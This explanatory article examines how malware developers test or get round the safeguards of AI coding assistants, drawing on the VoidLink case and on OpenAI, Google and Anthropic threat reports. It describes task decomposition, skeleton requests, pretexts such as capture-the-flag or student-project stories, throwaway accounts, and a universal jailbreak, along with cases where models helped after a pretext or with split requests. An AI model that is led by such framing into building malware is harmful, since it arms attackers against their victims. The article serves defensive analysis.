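# How malware developers test the refusals of AI coding assistants, and how to evaluate those refusals

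## What protects an AI coding assistant from misuse, and what is safeguard probing?

An AI coding assistant is a system, built on a large language model, that writes, edits and often runs code for a user. It may work in a chat window, a code editor or a terminal (a text window for typing commands). Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. People who write malware (software made to steal from, spy on or damage other people's computers) can use the same products as everyone else, so the companies use safeguards, which are measures that stop or limit misuse. These range from training a model to decline certain requests to banning accounts. Malware researchers have begun to ask whether some malware developers test these safeguards before relying on an assistant for a project. This is hard to determine, partly because a careful attacker and a tidy programmer can type much the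 same things.

### How a coding assistant differs from a chatbot

A coding assistant acts on the user's machine, whereas a chatbot produces text and leaves the user to decide what to do with it. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a loop in which the assistant gathers context, takes an action, checks the result and repeats until it has finished. To fix a failing test, for example, it might run the test, read the error, search the project for the relevant files, edit them and run the test again. It can open any file in the project folder and run any command that the user could run, and one instruction can set off dozens of actions. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) reports that earlier models completed a few lines in an editor, while current ones can work alone for hours or even days.

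This means that whether a request is harmless depends on the project's files as well as the request's wording. For example, "Fix the failing test" sounds harmless, but the work would be harmful if the project were malware.

Because the assistant's memory is limited, one project can also reach the model in many fragments, even when nobody is hiding anything. A session is one continuous piece of work with the assistant, including the files it reads and writes. Each new session in Claude Code starts without the earlier conversations, but the files carry over, along with standing instructions and short notes that the assistant saves as it works. When a long session fills the model's working memory, Claude Code replaces older exchanges with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed early instructions can get lost. Claude Code may also split large jobs among helper processes called subagents,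 which usually start with a blank context and return only a summary.

In some modes, Claude Code asks for approval before it edits a file or runs a command. This protects users from the assistant's mistakes but does little to stop a user who wants a harmful result and can approve the action.

### One request, followed through the layers

A programmer might ask for a routine that encrypts every file in a folder. A backup program needs such a routine so that a thief who takes the backup disk cannot read it, and ransomware needs one to lock a victim's files until the victim pays for the key. The request is dual-use, meaning that it serves legitimate work and crime equally well, and the code may be identical in both cases. When Anthropic published the rules for the filters on its model Claude Fable 5, it defined the prohibited use by its purpose, "encryption-for-extortion", and listed secure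 coding as a benign use. Code does not show who is doing the work or under what authorization, and Anthropic writes that these are the dividing line for the riskier kinds of security work.

The first safeguard is the model's own training. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex (the safety report that accompanied its release in February 2026), OpenAI sorts security requests into three grades. The model should fully answer low-risk dual-use requests, partially refuse high-risk ones by giving the most helpful answer it can without the risky detail, and refuse harmful actions against other people's systems. It has to decide based on the conversation and the files it has seen in the session. A draft ransom note in the same folder would strongly suggest misuse, but the model could take it into account only if it had opened that file.

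Another safeguard is the classifier, a separate model that labels requests, answers or the main model's internal states as allowed or not. OpenAI used two stages for GPT-5.3-Codex. A fast classifier decided whether the content concerned cybersecurity, and if it did, a slower reasoning model decided which grade it belonged to. The first stage might not have counted a request to encrypt a folder as cybersecurity, and then the second would not have run. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes another kind of classifier for higher-risk uses. It monitors the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. If their pattern suggests that harmful output is coming, the system holds back the text while another check decides whether to allow it.

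Classifiers often miss answers they should flag and flag answers they shouldn't. On examples that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, the reasoning monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex caught 88.8 percent of the answers it should have flagged, but only 24.1 percent of the answers it flagged should have been. OpenAI accepted the false alarms to miss fewer real cases. Anthropic makes a similar trade by having its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests a safety margin, which it widened for Fable 5. A system can also send suspicious requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a help page from the time of GPT-5.3-Codex, suspicious traffic went to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker security skills, which then answered.

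A review of the whole session can draw on much more evidence, since the sequence of requests, files and commands may reveal a purpose that is not stated in any single message. But the session must first be flagged. OpenAI sends flagged Codex sessions to deeper automated analysis and, in certain high-risk cases, to a person. If our encryption request and the requests around it all look ordinary, they raise no flag and this review does not begin. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company has since widened the context of its monitors across conversations for high-risk users, but this also requires the company to suspect those users already.

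Account enforcement also lets a provider act on a user's history. OpenAI records strikes against an account and can warn its holder, restrict the account's access to security capabilities, or suspend or ban it. Individual users are harder to track when another company's product passes on requests from thousands of its own customers. In its developer guidance, *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI asks such companies to attach a distinct identifier to each end user. If they don't, OpenAI may cut off the entire organization for one customer's behaviour.

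Human investigators supplement the automated systems. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a team that works from the company's detection tools, partners and public sources, tries to identify who is behind an activity where the evidence allows, bans the accounts and uses its findings to update the classifiers. Unlike the model and its classifiers, this team can draw on facts from outside the product.

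Finally, verified access gives wider permissions to users whose identity and purpose the company has checked. Applicants to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* supply details of their organization, a description of their security work and an assurance about their own security controls. The company learns something about their purpose before any request arrives, although it has to trust that the work will match the description. Users wouldn't need verification to encrypt a backup, but it matters for jobs such as taking malware apart to see how it works. Companies with similar aims can classify the same job differently. Anthropic lists this kind of malware analysis as benign for Fable 5, while OpenAI listed it among the uses of its verified programme for GPT-5.3-Codex.

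All of these safeguards except the training depend on the company running the model on its own servers. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its maker can't monitor that use. The only safeguard included in the download is the model's training to refuse.

### Request, session, account, actor

The layers are applied to different amounts of activity, and most disagreements about how well safeguards work arise because people are thinking of different amounts. These amounts can be described using four units.

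| Unit | What it takes in | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Request | One message and the answer or action that follows | The purpose, unless the message states it |
| Session | One continuous piece of work, with the files and commands | Earlier and later sessions |
| Account | Everything one login does, over months and across one company's products | The same person's other accounts, and work done elsewhere |
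| Actor | The person or group behind the activity, with all their accounts and tools | Little in principle, but no single company holds the whole record |

Published figures often don't distinguish between the lower two rows. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic's investigators Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) scored the risk of 832 banned accounts from their activity in chat, in Claude Code and through direct programming access. They call each account an actor, so one person with three accounts would presumably count three times.

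A request-level check is fast and can block one request without interrupting the rest of a legitimate user's work. In early 2026 OpenAI said it planned to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases, so that fewer people would need to verify themselves. But a single request holds the least information about a user's purpose, and OpenAI's own threat analysis supports looking at more than one request at a time. The GPT-5.3-Codex card states that the most serious cyber risk is best assessed in terms of operations or campaigns, and the Astra card warns that steps the rules allow individually can add up to an attack when someone spreads them over several sessions, accounts or products.

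For technical reasons, a monitor sometimes cannot assess a whole session. Astra, for example, has a separate monitor that checks whether the model itself exceeds its instructions. When requests arrive through OpenAI's API without a persistent conversation identifier, this monitor cannot link them into one session.

### Probing and the things that resemble it

Probing means making requests to find out what a safeguard allows. The prober may have no other use for the answer. Security testers do the same thing with a company's permission, which is called red-teaming. Here, probing refers only to what attackers do.

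Two related terms describe the form of a request rather than its motive. A skeleton request asks for the plan or bare structure of a program and leaves the harmful functions for later. Task decomposition splits a harmful project into requests that each look harmless. OpenAI calls the danger "mosaic decomposition", describes it as under-studied, and lists it among the risks that remained after all its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. The worry is that someone could get real help with a complex campaign from a series of answers, even if classifiers correctly rate each one as low-risk.

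A skeleton request in a log could have any of three explanations. The user may be testing the safeguard. The user may be working around an earlier refusal to get the same output another way, which doesn't require any interest in where the limit lies in general. Or the user may simply be programming. Developers ask for a plan, then a structure, then the parts, because that is a sensible way to build software, and Claude Code has a mode for this in which the assistant proposes a plan without changing the source files. A malware author can work this way for the same reason.

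So the form of a request is weak evidence of the developer's motive. It is more telling when the approach changes right after a refusal, which suggests a workaround, or when the requests include things the project didn't need, which suggests a test. A stated reason would be better evidence still, though few people write one down. Motives can also be mixed, as when a developer asks for a structure to save time and notices in passing that the assistant did not object. Much of this discussion arose from VoidLink, a Linux malware framework whose developer had an assistant plan it around a thin skeleton. Check Point Research, the security company's research group, said it remained unclear whether this approach was pragmatic or a deliberate way past the guardrails.

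### Where the evidence comes from

Company reports draw on the largest body of material because the company has the prompts and the accounts, but they cover only the people it caught. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts banned between March 2025 and March 2026, chosen from a larger number of banned accounts because they had left enough detail to classify. Eighty percent of the 832 had misused Claude Code. This figure describes detected and well-documented misuse of one company's products and does not measure what share of malware authors use coding assistants. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 percent between the two halves of the year, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

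Recovered logs come from the attacker's side, because coding assistants keep records where their users work. Claude Code, for instance, writes every message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's own machine. If an attacker leaves such files on an exposed server, outsiders can read requests that no company chose to publish. Which records survive is a matter of luck, and they may be incomplete. *VoidLink shows how one developer used AI to build a powerful Linux malware* (Security Affairs) quotes a Check Point report saying that Check Point had helper files that preserved key portions of the original instructions, but not the full conversation. If a partial log contains no refusal, the assistant may never have refused, or the refusal may have been in the missing part. Careless attackers are also over-represented in recovered logs. Check Point Research (2026), in its digest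 of AI threats for January and February, makes a similar point about criminal forums, where the more capable actors leave far fewer traces.

Experiments are the only source of evidence in which someone controls the conditions and can count the failures, but those conditions differ from real use. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of a fixed set of adversarial cybersecurity prompts, against 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that protect the product. It also used prompts that attacking programs had generated to defeat earlier models, which put the predecessor at a disadvantage. The result measures one layer of protection under a hard test and does not measure how often a criminal using the product gets what he asks for.

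A test that includes the classifiers can still leave out most of what matters when a task is split across sessions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a version of GPT-5.3-Codex with the reasoning monitor switched on. In about ten hours of manual work, it built a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards on many different tasks. With up to 200 tries, the jailbreak succeeded on roughly 78 percent of a set of forbidden requests. This is strong evidence that a skilled tester could beat both the model's refusals and the monitor. But the jailbreak used a single user message, so the test doesn't show how the safeguards would handle a project spread over weeks of ordinary-looking sessions, or whether account enforcement would have noticed the repeated tries.

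## Did VoidLink's developer test the safeguards first?

VoidLink is a Linux malware framework, a set of programs for breaking into servers, staying hidden on them for long periods, and collecting data and passwords. It mainly targets the rented cloud servers on which many companies run their software. Check Point Research's *Unveiling VoidLink* (2026), the first public account, appeared on 13 January and described samples found the month before. The researchers thought several highly skilled developers had written the framework. They had seen no infections and did not know what it was for. Its makers might have intended it for criminals, for a single customer, or for sale as a legitimate penetration-testing tool (one used in authorized break-ins to find weaknesses in an organization's defences).

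A week later, Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) gave a different explanation for the quality of the code, attributing almost all of it to an AI assistant, probably working under one person's direction. The case is the clearest public record of a skeleton request in a malware project because some of the planning material survived, although the conversation in which the developer made the request did not.

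### What the exposed directory contained

The developer used TRAE SOLO, the paid coding assistant in ByteDance's code editor TRAE. TRAE automatically saved parts of the developer's instructions in helper files. Check Point Research believes the developer copied these files to a server along with the source code and left the directory publicly accessible.

One of the helper files is an instruction document in Chinese from the start of the project. Its first item instructs the model not to implement code or give technical details of adversarial techniques. The document also points the model to a text file describing the architecture of a system through which an operator controls infected machines, with instructions to break that architecture into components. Another item refers to an existing code repository, and the researchers infer from it that the developer supplied a minimal codebase,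 which the assistant later rewrote from end to end. Finally, the document calls for an assessment of legal and compliance risks, a summary of the architecture and a roadmap for turning the design into a working system.

TRAE composed the document, which ends with the assistant's confirmation that it will start work once it receives the text file. The rest may therefore mix the developer's instructions with the assistant's own account of the task. This matters most for the ban on adversarial detail. The developer may have written the ban to shape the request, but if the assistant wrote it, it might record a partial refusal. Check Point Research treats the ban as the developer's instruction and does not discuss the other possibility. It published only the document's headings and a description of each, which is too little to show who wrote the ban.

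### From plan to working program in a week

The directory also held a much larger set of plans, specifications and progress reports. The earliest, dated 27 November 2025, sets out 20 weeks of work for three teams, divided into sprints (short blocks of work that each produce something that runs). All the planning material together covers more than 30 weeks. Yet a test file dated 4 December records a working program of over 88,000 lines. Check Point Research concluded that an AI model had generated the plan, including the three teams, and that one person had then probably used the plan to direct the assistant.

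The 30 weeks are a language model's estimate for teams that probably never existed, so comparing them with one week does not show how much longer people would have needed. The line count comes from the project's own files, but there is better evidence of the speed from outside the project. By about 4 December, someone had submitted a compiled version to VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware, and this submission started the research.

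The starting date is also less certain than the file dates suggest. In February 2026, Talos, Cisco's threat research group, reported that it knew of several VoidLink victims from as early as September 2025. It attributed the attacks to a group it calls UAT-9921. Talos judged that the early victims had version 1.0 and that the dates in the recovered documents belonged to version 2.0, so the two accounts do not necessarily conflict. The Hacker News' *UAT-9921 Deploys VoidLink Malware to Target Technology and Financial Sectors* (2026) goes further and suggests that work may have begun much earlier than November.

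If Talos is right about the versions, the week in November produced a new version of a program that already worked. Someone rebuilding an existing program has a good reason to begin with its architecture and a plan. But the developer would also have had months to learn what assistants refuse, and the November document would not cover the first attempt. It is also unclear how a version that already had victims relates to the "minimal" codebase that the developer supposedly supplied. Perhaps the developer gave the assistant only part of it.

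### Two explanations for asking for a plan first

In its January report, Check Point Research doesn't settle whether the developer asked for a plan first to work efficiently or to get past the guardrails, but it leans slightly toward the second explanation. In its table of the document's contents, it describes the instruction to hold back code and adversarial detail as a likely attempt to get around the safety constraints, and the compliance assessment as a likely way to make the project look credible.

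By March, Check Point Research no longer mentioned that the plan might have been a way around the safeguards. Its digest for January and February presented the plan as disciplined engineering and stated as fact that VoidLink had a single developer, which the January report had called likely. The digest gave no new evidence for either change.

The ordinary explanation is what the researchers call spec-driven development. The programmer writes down what the program should do, has the assistant turn this into a plan, divides the plan into tasks and only then lets the assistant write code. Detailed specifications leave the model less room to misinterpret the task, and each sprint ends with a working version that the programmer can return to if a later sprint goes wrong. According to the digest, legitimate developers moved towards this approach during 2025. TRAE was built for it too. Unit 221B's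 *Unveiling Trae* describes a mode that guides the user through setting up a project and breaks the work into tasks.

The best evidence for the ordinary explanation is that the developer used the plan. Check Point Research compared the source code with the coding standards in the planning documents and found such a close match that it had little doubt the assistant had written the code to those standards. A developer who only wanted to test a safeguard would not have needed to use the plan, so there is no clear sign of probing. The request could still have been a workaround, because a workaround also produces something the project needs.

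Specification-first development explains why the document told the model to hold off on code. It explains the ban on adversarial detail less well. The design for a program that hides on other people's servers must eventually cover how it hides, so a plan that leaves this out is less useful. A developer who expected a refusal would have a reason to leave it out, since a plan without such details gives a filter little to flag. The ban is the best evidence that the developer had the safeguards in mind, but only if the developer wrote it. Alternatively, the architecture file may already have contained the details, and the developer only wanted them organized.

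The compliance assessment is weaker evidence. It looks out of place in a criminal project and may have been a cover story, but the assistant could have added it as a standard part of a project plan, or the developer could have meant it sincerely. Cisco Talos found that VoidLink logs every action and has three access levels, including "Viewer". Such features are rare in similar frameworks and useful when an operation has legal or corporate oversight. Talos therefore could not rule out that the activity it saw was part of red-team exercises, even though the operators used exploits and previously obtained passwords to get in.

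A company that carries out authorized attacks would have a use for a compliance assessment. It would also have reason to word its requests cautiously, because assistants sometimes refuse legitimate security work. So even proof that the developer was working around the safeguards would not establish a crime.

A file name in the document suggests that the developer was not trying very hard to hide the project's purpose. The architecture file's name referred openly to command and control, the usual term for the system that directs infected machines. Security testers use the term too, so the name alone would not have identified the user as a malware developer. But someone carefully disguising the request would probably have renamed the file.

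The digest reports that criminals on forums were then refining ways to split requests and approach forbidden output in stages. It is plausible that VoidLink's developer had the same idea, but Check Point Research does not connect the developer to those discussions.

The two explanations can both be true. Ordinary practice is enough to explain why the plan came before the code. If the ban on adversarial detail came from the developer, it suggests that the developer also expected the model to refuse.

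### How the developer worked afterwards

If the plan was the first step in a strategy of disguise, the later requests would probably be disguised too. Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* provides some evidence on this from a separate data dump. The dump contained the development history of VoidLink's rootkit, the part that hides the malware from the infected machine's own tools. Elastic attributes it to the same Chinese-speaking actor because the code comments and the use of Alibaba's cloud servers match.

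The dump held at least four generations of the rootkit and about ten successive versions of one component. Elastic Security Labs infers from these that a person set the requirements and tested the results on real systems, while a language model wrote the first versions and fixed the errors the person reported. One file's changelog groups the fixes into numbered rounds, at least one of which is openly about concealment. Elastic thinks each round corresponds to a request.

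If the changelog's headings reflect how the developer worded the requests, the model was helping with openly suspicious work, and the developer had either stopped disguising it or never started. But the headings could equally be the model's summary of its work. Elastic also doesn't identify the model that wrote the rootkit code, so the developer may have used a more permissive one for this part.

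The dump also contains abandoned attempts, at least one of which was dropped for a technical reason. According to a comment, the developers moved one function to another component because it was more stable there. Refusals are hard to find in files like these because a refused request usually produces no code.

Other researchers disagree about how carefully the developer worked. Sysdig, a cloud security company, examined the program itself and put the probability of AI assistance at 70 to 80 percent in its *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026), published four days before the recovered documents became public. Sysdig thought a skilled developer had supplied the architecture and security expertise and had used AI to speed up the routine parts.

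*VoidLink*, Downing's analysis for the security company Ontinue, is less flattering. He found numbered phase labels in the finished program, with one number missing and another used twice. He took this as a sign that the model had answered separate prompts with nothing to keep them consistent, and that nobody had reviewed the result closely. Task decomposition would produce separate prompts, but so would any long project, so the labels are not evidence for one explanation over the other.

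These findings contradict Check Point, the research group's parent company, which claimed in its summary of the digest that AI involvement left no traces in the code. Sysdig had inferred AI involvement from such traces before anyone published the planning documents. The traces can show that a model wrote the code, but they are very little evidence of what it had refused to write.

VoidLink may also have had more than one developer. Cisco Talos writes that the development seems to have been split into teams, but it doesn't explain why it thinks so, and the planning documents alone could give that impression. If several people worked on VoidLink, they may have used separate accounts or different assistants. The instruction document would then cover only one person's requests, and someone else could have tested the safeguards.

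### A reproduction that began with the finished plan

Check Point Research also repeated the project's coding stage by giving the recovered documents to a model in the standard version of TRAE and telling it to implement the framework sprint by sprint. For each sprint, the model followed the feature lists, coding guidelines and acceptance criteria, and wrote tests. Its code came to resemble VoidLink's in structure and content. The researchers concluded that a developer working this way can leave almost all the coding to the model and concentrate on testing, integration and refining the specifications.

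This is good evidence that an assistant could have written VoidLink from these specifications, but much weaker evidence about safeguards. The report does not give the number of requests or indicate whether the model refused any of them, so readers cannot tell whether it complied at once or only after several attempts.

The report also doesn't name the model. When Unit 221B described TRAE, the editor offered Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the selection may have changed by the time of VoidLink. Without the model's name, nobody can say whose safeguards failed or repeat the test on the same model. Check Point Research says the choice of model affected the quality and style of the code, but doesn't say whether it affected which requests the model refused.

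The test's most serious limit is that the researchers already had the finished documents, so they skipped the design step, which is the step the disputed request belongs to. The test shows that a model would build malware from a complete plan, but not whether it would have done so without one.

To find out whether the plan helped the developer get past the safeguards, the researchers would have had to ask the same model for the same functions with and without the finished documents, enough times to compare the refusal rates. If the direct requests had worked just as well, the plan would have given the developer no advantage against the safeguards, though the developer might still have believed that it did.

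### What would settle the question

The full conversation would help the most because it would show whether the developer or the assistant introduced the ban on adversarial detail, and whether the assistant had just refused a more direct request. If the conversation opened with the request for a plan, ordinary planning would be more likely, although the developer could have learned the limits in an earlier session or from someone else.

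The requests that followed also matter. A developer who was only planning would probably ask for the concealment functions by name once the specifications were ready, while one who was avoiding the safeguards would have a reason to keep splitting those functions into parts that looked harmless.

Probing might look like the developer repeating one request in several wordings, or sending it to several models, and noting which attempts got past the safeguards. Attempts that the developer dropped because the code crashed would not count as probing.

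ByteDance and the company whose model answered may each have a record of the developer's conversation with the AI assistant. OpenAI could read the prompts when it described users who asked for the building blocks of malware. But the outside researchers who studied VoidLink had only the program and files the developer left behind, and none of them reports finding a refusal.

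## What do AI companies see when they refuse malware developers?

The company that runs a model can read both the request the model refused and the one that came next, which is the evidence that was missing in the VoidLink case. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all published cases in which their models refused a malware developer, and in most of them the developer kept using the model. But the published accounts are short, with few counts and almost no dates, so readers usually have to take the company's word for the order of events.

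### Asking for the parts

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (October 2025) describes a Russian-speaking operator who used several ChatGPT accounts to develop programs for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers. OpenAI links the accounts to criminal groups because it saw evidence of the work posted in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminals.

The model refused direct requests for malicious code, such as keyloggers (programs that record what a person types). The operator mostly asked instead for what OpenAI calls building-block code, pieces that also have legitimate uses. OpenAI thinks the operator probably put the pieces together elsewhere, but says it can't verify what happened off its platform.

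Asking for malware in parts defeats a check that looks at one request at a time, since each part could belong to a legitimate program. A check of the whole account has more evidence. The operator used only a few accounts and returned to the same code in several conversations, which OpenAI took as a sign of ongoing development rather than occasional testing. As with VoidLink, the operator kept building on the answers, so testing refusals was probably not the main purpose, although the operator may well have learned what the model would refuse in the process.

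OpenAI presents the requests for parts as a result of the refusals. This is plausible, but OpenAI doesn't say how many direct requests the operator made or whether they came first. A malware author needs the parts anyway and might have asked for many of them without being refused. OpenAI saw the refusals, so its evidence is better than Check Point Research's was for VoidLink, but it doesn't establish that the refusals changed how the operator worked.

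Some of the parts were also fairly suspicious on their own. OpenAI writes that its model refused requests with no legitimate application, yet it also reports that the operator used ChatGPT to produce working code for bypassing Windows' built-in security warnings. A penetration tester might want such code too, so the request may have been dual-use, but a reviewer could have reason to question it without seeing the rest of the project. Which requests got through probably depended on both where OpenAI drew the line and how the operator divided the work.

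The case comes from OpenAI's report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), which places many dual-use requests, such as requests to modify code, in a "gray zone". OpenAI says it therefore looks for patterns in an actor's behaviour instead of judging isolated interactions.

### A new account for every improvement

Four months earlier, OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) described a developer who left much less of a pattern to find. The developer, apparently also a Russian speaker, was working on Windows malware that posed as a popular gaming tool, and signed up for ChatGPT with temporary email addresses. The developer used each account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned it and opened another.

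A review of either the session or the whole account would have found only one small repair, because the account contained nothing else. Strikes against an account also have little effect if its owner never comes back. To see the whole project, OpenAI had to recognize that one actor was behind all the accounts.

It managed this through what it calls a "scaled cyber abuse detection process", which it doesn't explain. Some of the conversations may have revealed the project's purpose. Splitting a project hides its purpose only when each part looks harmless, and the developer asked for help with code that reported each newly infected victim.

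OpenAI mentions no refusals in the ScopeCreep case. The throwaway accounts seem to have been meant to avoid tracing and bans, since using a new account does little to change how the model answers a request. This precaution seems to have failed fairly early. OpenAI banned the accounts and worked with the code-hosting service to take down the fake tool. Some samples had reached VirusTotal, but OpenAI saw no sign of wide distribution.

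Accounts that are short-lived or used for only one kind of task can have more ordinary explanations. The October report from OpenAI also describes a cluster of Korean-speaking malware developers whose accounts each seemed to keep to one kind of task. A team with specialized members would produce the same pattern. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described attackers who registered accounts automatically and cycled through them, partly to exploit free trials and get around usage limits, so some account-switching is meant to save money.

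### Changing the story

The clearest published record of an attacker adjusting to a refusal is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025). It describes an attacker linked to China who asked Google's model Gemini to identify weaknesses in a system the attacker had already compromised. Gemini replied that a detailed answer would not be safe. The attacker then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a competition in which players practise breaking into systems, and Gemini gave information that could help with the real break-in. Afterwards the attacker used the same cover story for many other requests, including some for developing web shells, small programs for controlling a web server remotely.

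This is closer to probing than either of OpenAI's cases. The attacker first changed the story to get an answer to one particular question, which was a workaround. The attacker then reused the story for other tasks, applying a general lesson about what the safeguard allowed. Google Threat Intelligence Group says only that the attacker "appeared to learn from this interaction", and nothing in its account suggests a deliberate attempt to map the safeguard's limits.

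The attacker also didn't need to split up the request, only to change its claimed purpose. A check of that single request could therefore cover everything except whether the claim was true. Google Threat Intelligence Group points out that the same questions would have been harmless coming from a real competitor.

The same report covers TEMP.Zagros, a hacking group backed by the Iranian state, which was moving from public tools to its own malware. When Gemini gave the group safety responses, the group used various pretexts to get past them, such as being a student with a final university project. Google Threat Intelligence Group doesn't say which pretexts succeeded. But to get help with a script, the group had to show Gemini the code, which still contained the address of its control server and an encryption key. This helped Google disrupt the campaign.

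Google Threat Intelligence Group's next report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026), describes a group linked to China that it calls UNC795. The group used Gemini several days a week to fix its code, do research and build tools for break-ins. Gemini did not comply when the group tried to create capabilities that Google's policies prohibit. Google doesn't say how the group reacted, but such regular use suggests that it found the permitted help useful.

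In the same report, Google Threat Intelligence Group describes HONESTCUE, malware that itself requests a short piece of code from Gemini while running, for use in its next step. Google thinks the request probably wouldn't seem malicious to someone who didn't know where it came from. A reviewer would have no project folder to inspect and no developer returning to the same code, because the context that makes the request harmful is all in the program that sends it.

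### Nine refusals in ten, and then smaller sessions

Only one of the companies' malware cases includes a refusal figure. It appears in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. An Iranian actor, which Anthropic calls GTG-30006, used free Claude accounts to develop surveillance malware and fake login pages aimed at people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten direct, openly malicious requests. The actor also broke projects into web-development requests that each looked harmless, and Anthropic says its safeguards "performed less consistently" when the actor spread the work over later, smaller sessions. Claude ended up helping to build a modular spying program for Windows.

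This is the best evidence from a provider that splitting a task gets more help than asking for it directly. It is also an admission against Anthropic's interest, which makes it easier to believe. But it doesn't show how much the splitting helped, because Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the split requests. The requests also differed in content, and a model should refuse to write a web page less often than a keylogger, even when the same person asks for both. Readers can't tell whether "nine out of ten" refers to ten requests or to a proportion of hundreds.

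The accounts belonged to 16 organizations with one operator each, so a review of any one of them would probably have covered only part of the work. GTG-30006 combined the methods from OpenAI's two cases by splitting its work into harmless-looking parts and spreading it across accounts. Anthropic still identified the actor and banned the accounts, but it doesn't say how long this took.

Safeguards can miss a harmful project even when nobody seems to be splitting it up on purpose. In another of Anthropic's cases, two units associated with Iranian security agencies built surveillance software, including a malicious browser extension disguised as a prayer-times tool. Claude refused explicit requests to profile people or write propaganda, but the safeguards let through many requests for software that others could use for profiling.

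Some attackers don't use accounts of their own. A French-speaking hacktivist in the same report ran a month-long campaign on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model. The hacktivist's tool switched between keys so that the attack traffic blended in with the owners' traffic. A reviewer who checks the history of a stolen key therefore sees mostly the owner's activity, and disabling the key also cuts off the owner.

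Anthropic says little about what malware developers did after it banned them, but its other cases suggest what they could do. When it banned the accounts behind a reseller service for biology researchers, the service's operator regained access within days and later arranged to send sensitive requests to more permissive models. The Chinese AI company Zhipu wanted American models' answers to security problems to train its own model. It gave up on Claude Fable and turned to an older Claude model and another company's leading model because it judged their safeguards to be weaker. Neither was writing malware, but a malware developer could also switch models. The company that refused would then see the requests stop, as it would if its safeguard had worked.

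### What 832 banned accounts add

Individual cases can't show what is common. The study by Guru and colleagues covers many more accounts, although only well-documented ones. For each account, they summarized the observed activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. They found malware development in 560 accounts, or 67.3 percent of those studied.

Guru and colleagues list custom scripts and automated account management among the things users in that category built, so the figure is not the share of accounts that produced finished malware. They also give no refusal rate. An account could count towards the 560 whether Claude had helped with everything or had refused the worst requests.

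The risk scores need similar care. Guru and colleagues scored each account out of 100 by adding points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. They added the points instead of multiplying them so that an account with working malware but no known victim would still rank as a concern. The total therefore doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed.

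The scores also draw on Anthropic's own safety classifiers. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 percent, and better classifiers could have contributed to that rise by changing both which accounts the company caught and how those accounts scored.

The rise doesn't seem to come from people writing more malware. The wider category that includes malware development became 12 percent less frequent in the second half of the year, while searching for user accounts on a target's systems became 8.9 percent more frequent. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that more users were asking for help with networks they had already entered.

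In response, Anthropic expanded its classifiers to catch the techniques associated with high scores and began developing signals for attacks in which the model carries out many steps by itself. It has also introduced real-time blocking of prohibited requests, such as those for ransomware, on its most capable models. This can stop an openly malicious request before the model answers, but it is less suited to catching the most dangerous users, who the study found often look ordinary in the kind and number of techniques they use. According to Guru and colleagues, these users differ from others in how they get the model to link the techniques into a whole operation.

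### Did the attackers gain anything new?

OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given the Russian-speaking operator new capabilities, or directions that the operator couldn't have found in public sources. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that it had not yet seen government-backed hackers or propaganda operations achieve "breakthrough capabilities". Anthropic wrote in its September report that none of the cyber operations it described depended on an entirely new technique.

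These claims are credible because the companies can read their models' answers and compare them with publicly known methods. But that comparison doesn't measure uplift, which is what an attacker achieves with the assistant beyond what he would achieve without it. Someone who could never have turned the public material into a working program gains a great deal from an assistant that does it for him, even if all of the code is conventional.

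Anthropic accepts this distinction. It looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation, and concludes that the attacks are familiar but now take much less effort to carry out. In one case, a Russian espionage group had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until they no longer detected it. People have long done this by hand, but automating it gives defenders less time to benefit from each new detection.

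The claim that nothing was entirely novel also depends on what counts as a technique. The Anthropic report describes a group in China whose AI-assisted research found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Looking for unknown flaws is an old technique, so the case is consistent with the claim, even though the flaws themselves were newly discovered.

The statement in Google's February report covered government-backed hackers and propaganda operations, but not ordinary criminals. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals planning a mass attack had an exploit for a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped them find the flaw and write the exploit, because the code had textbook formatting and a severity score that the model had apparently made up.

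Google does not believe the criminals used Gemini, so it had no conversation to read and knew a model was involved only from the finished exploit. If they used another company's model, that company may have had the requests in its records without recognizing them. If they ran an open-weight model on their own machines, no company had a record of the requests.

OpenAI's conclusion has the same limitation, because OpenAI could not track the building blocks after they left ChatGPT. Cisco Talos studied logs from attackers' own machines, and its finding contradicts OpenAI's.

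### Who is missing from the banned accounts

The companies base their conclusions on the accounts they caught, and whether they catch an account depends partly on how its owner behaves. An openly malicious request is likely to bring both a refusal and an investigation, so developers who ask directly are probably over-represented, which would make the models seem to refuse malware developers more often than they do. A developer whose requests all looked ordinary may never have been refused or flagged, and would not appear in the reports.

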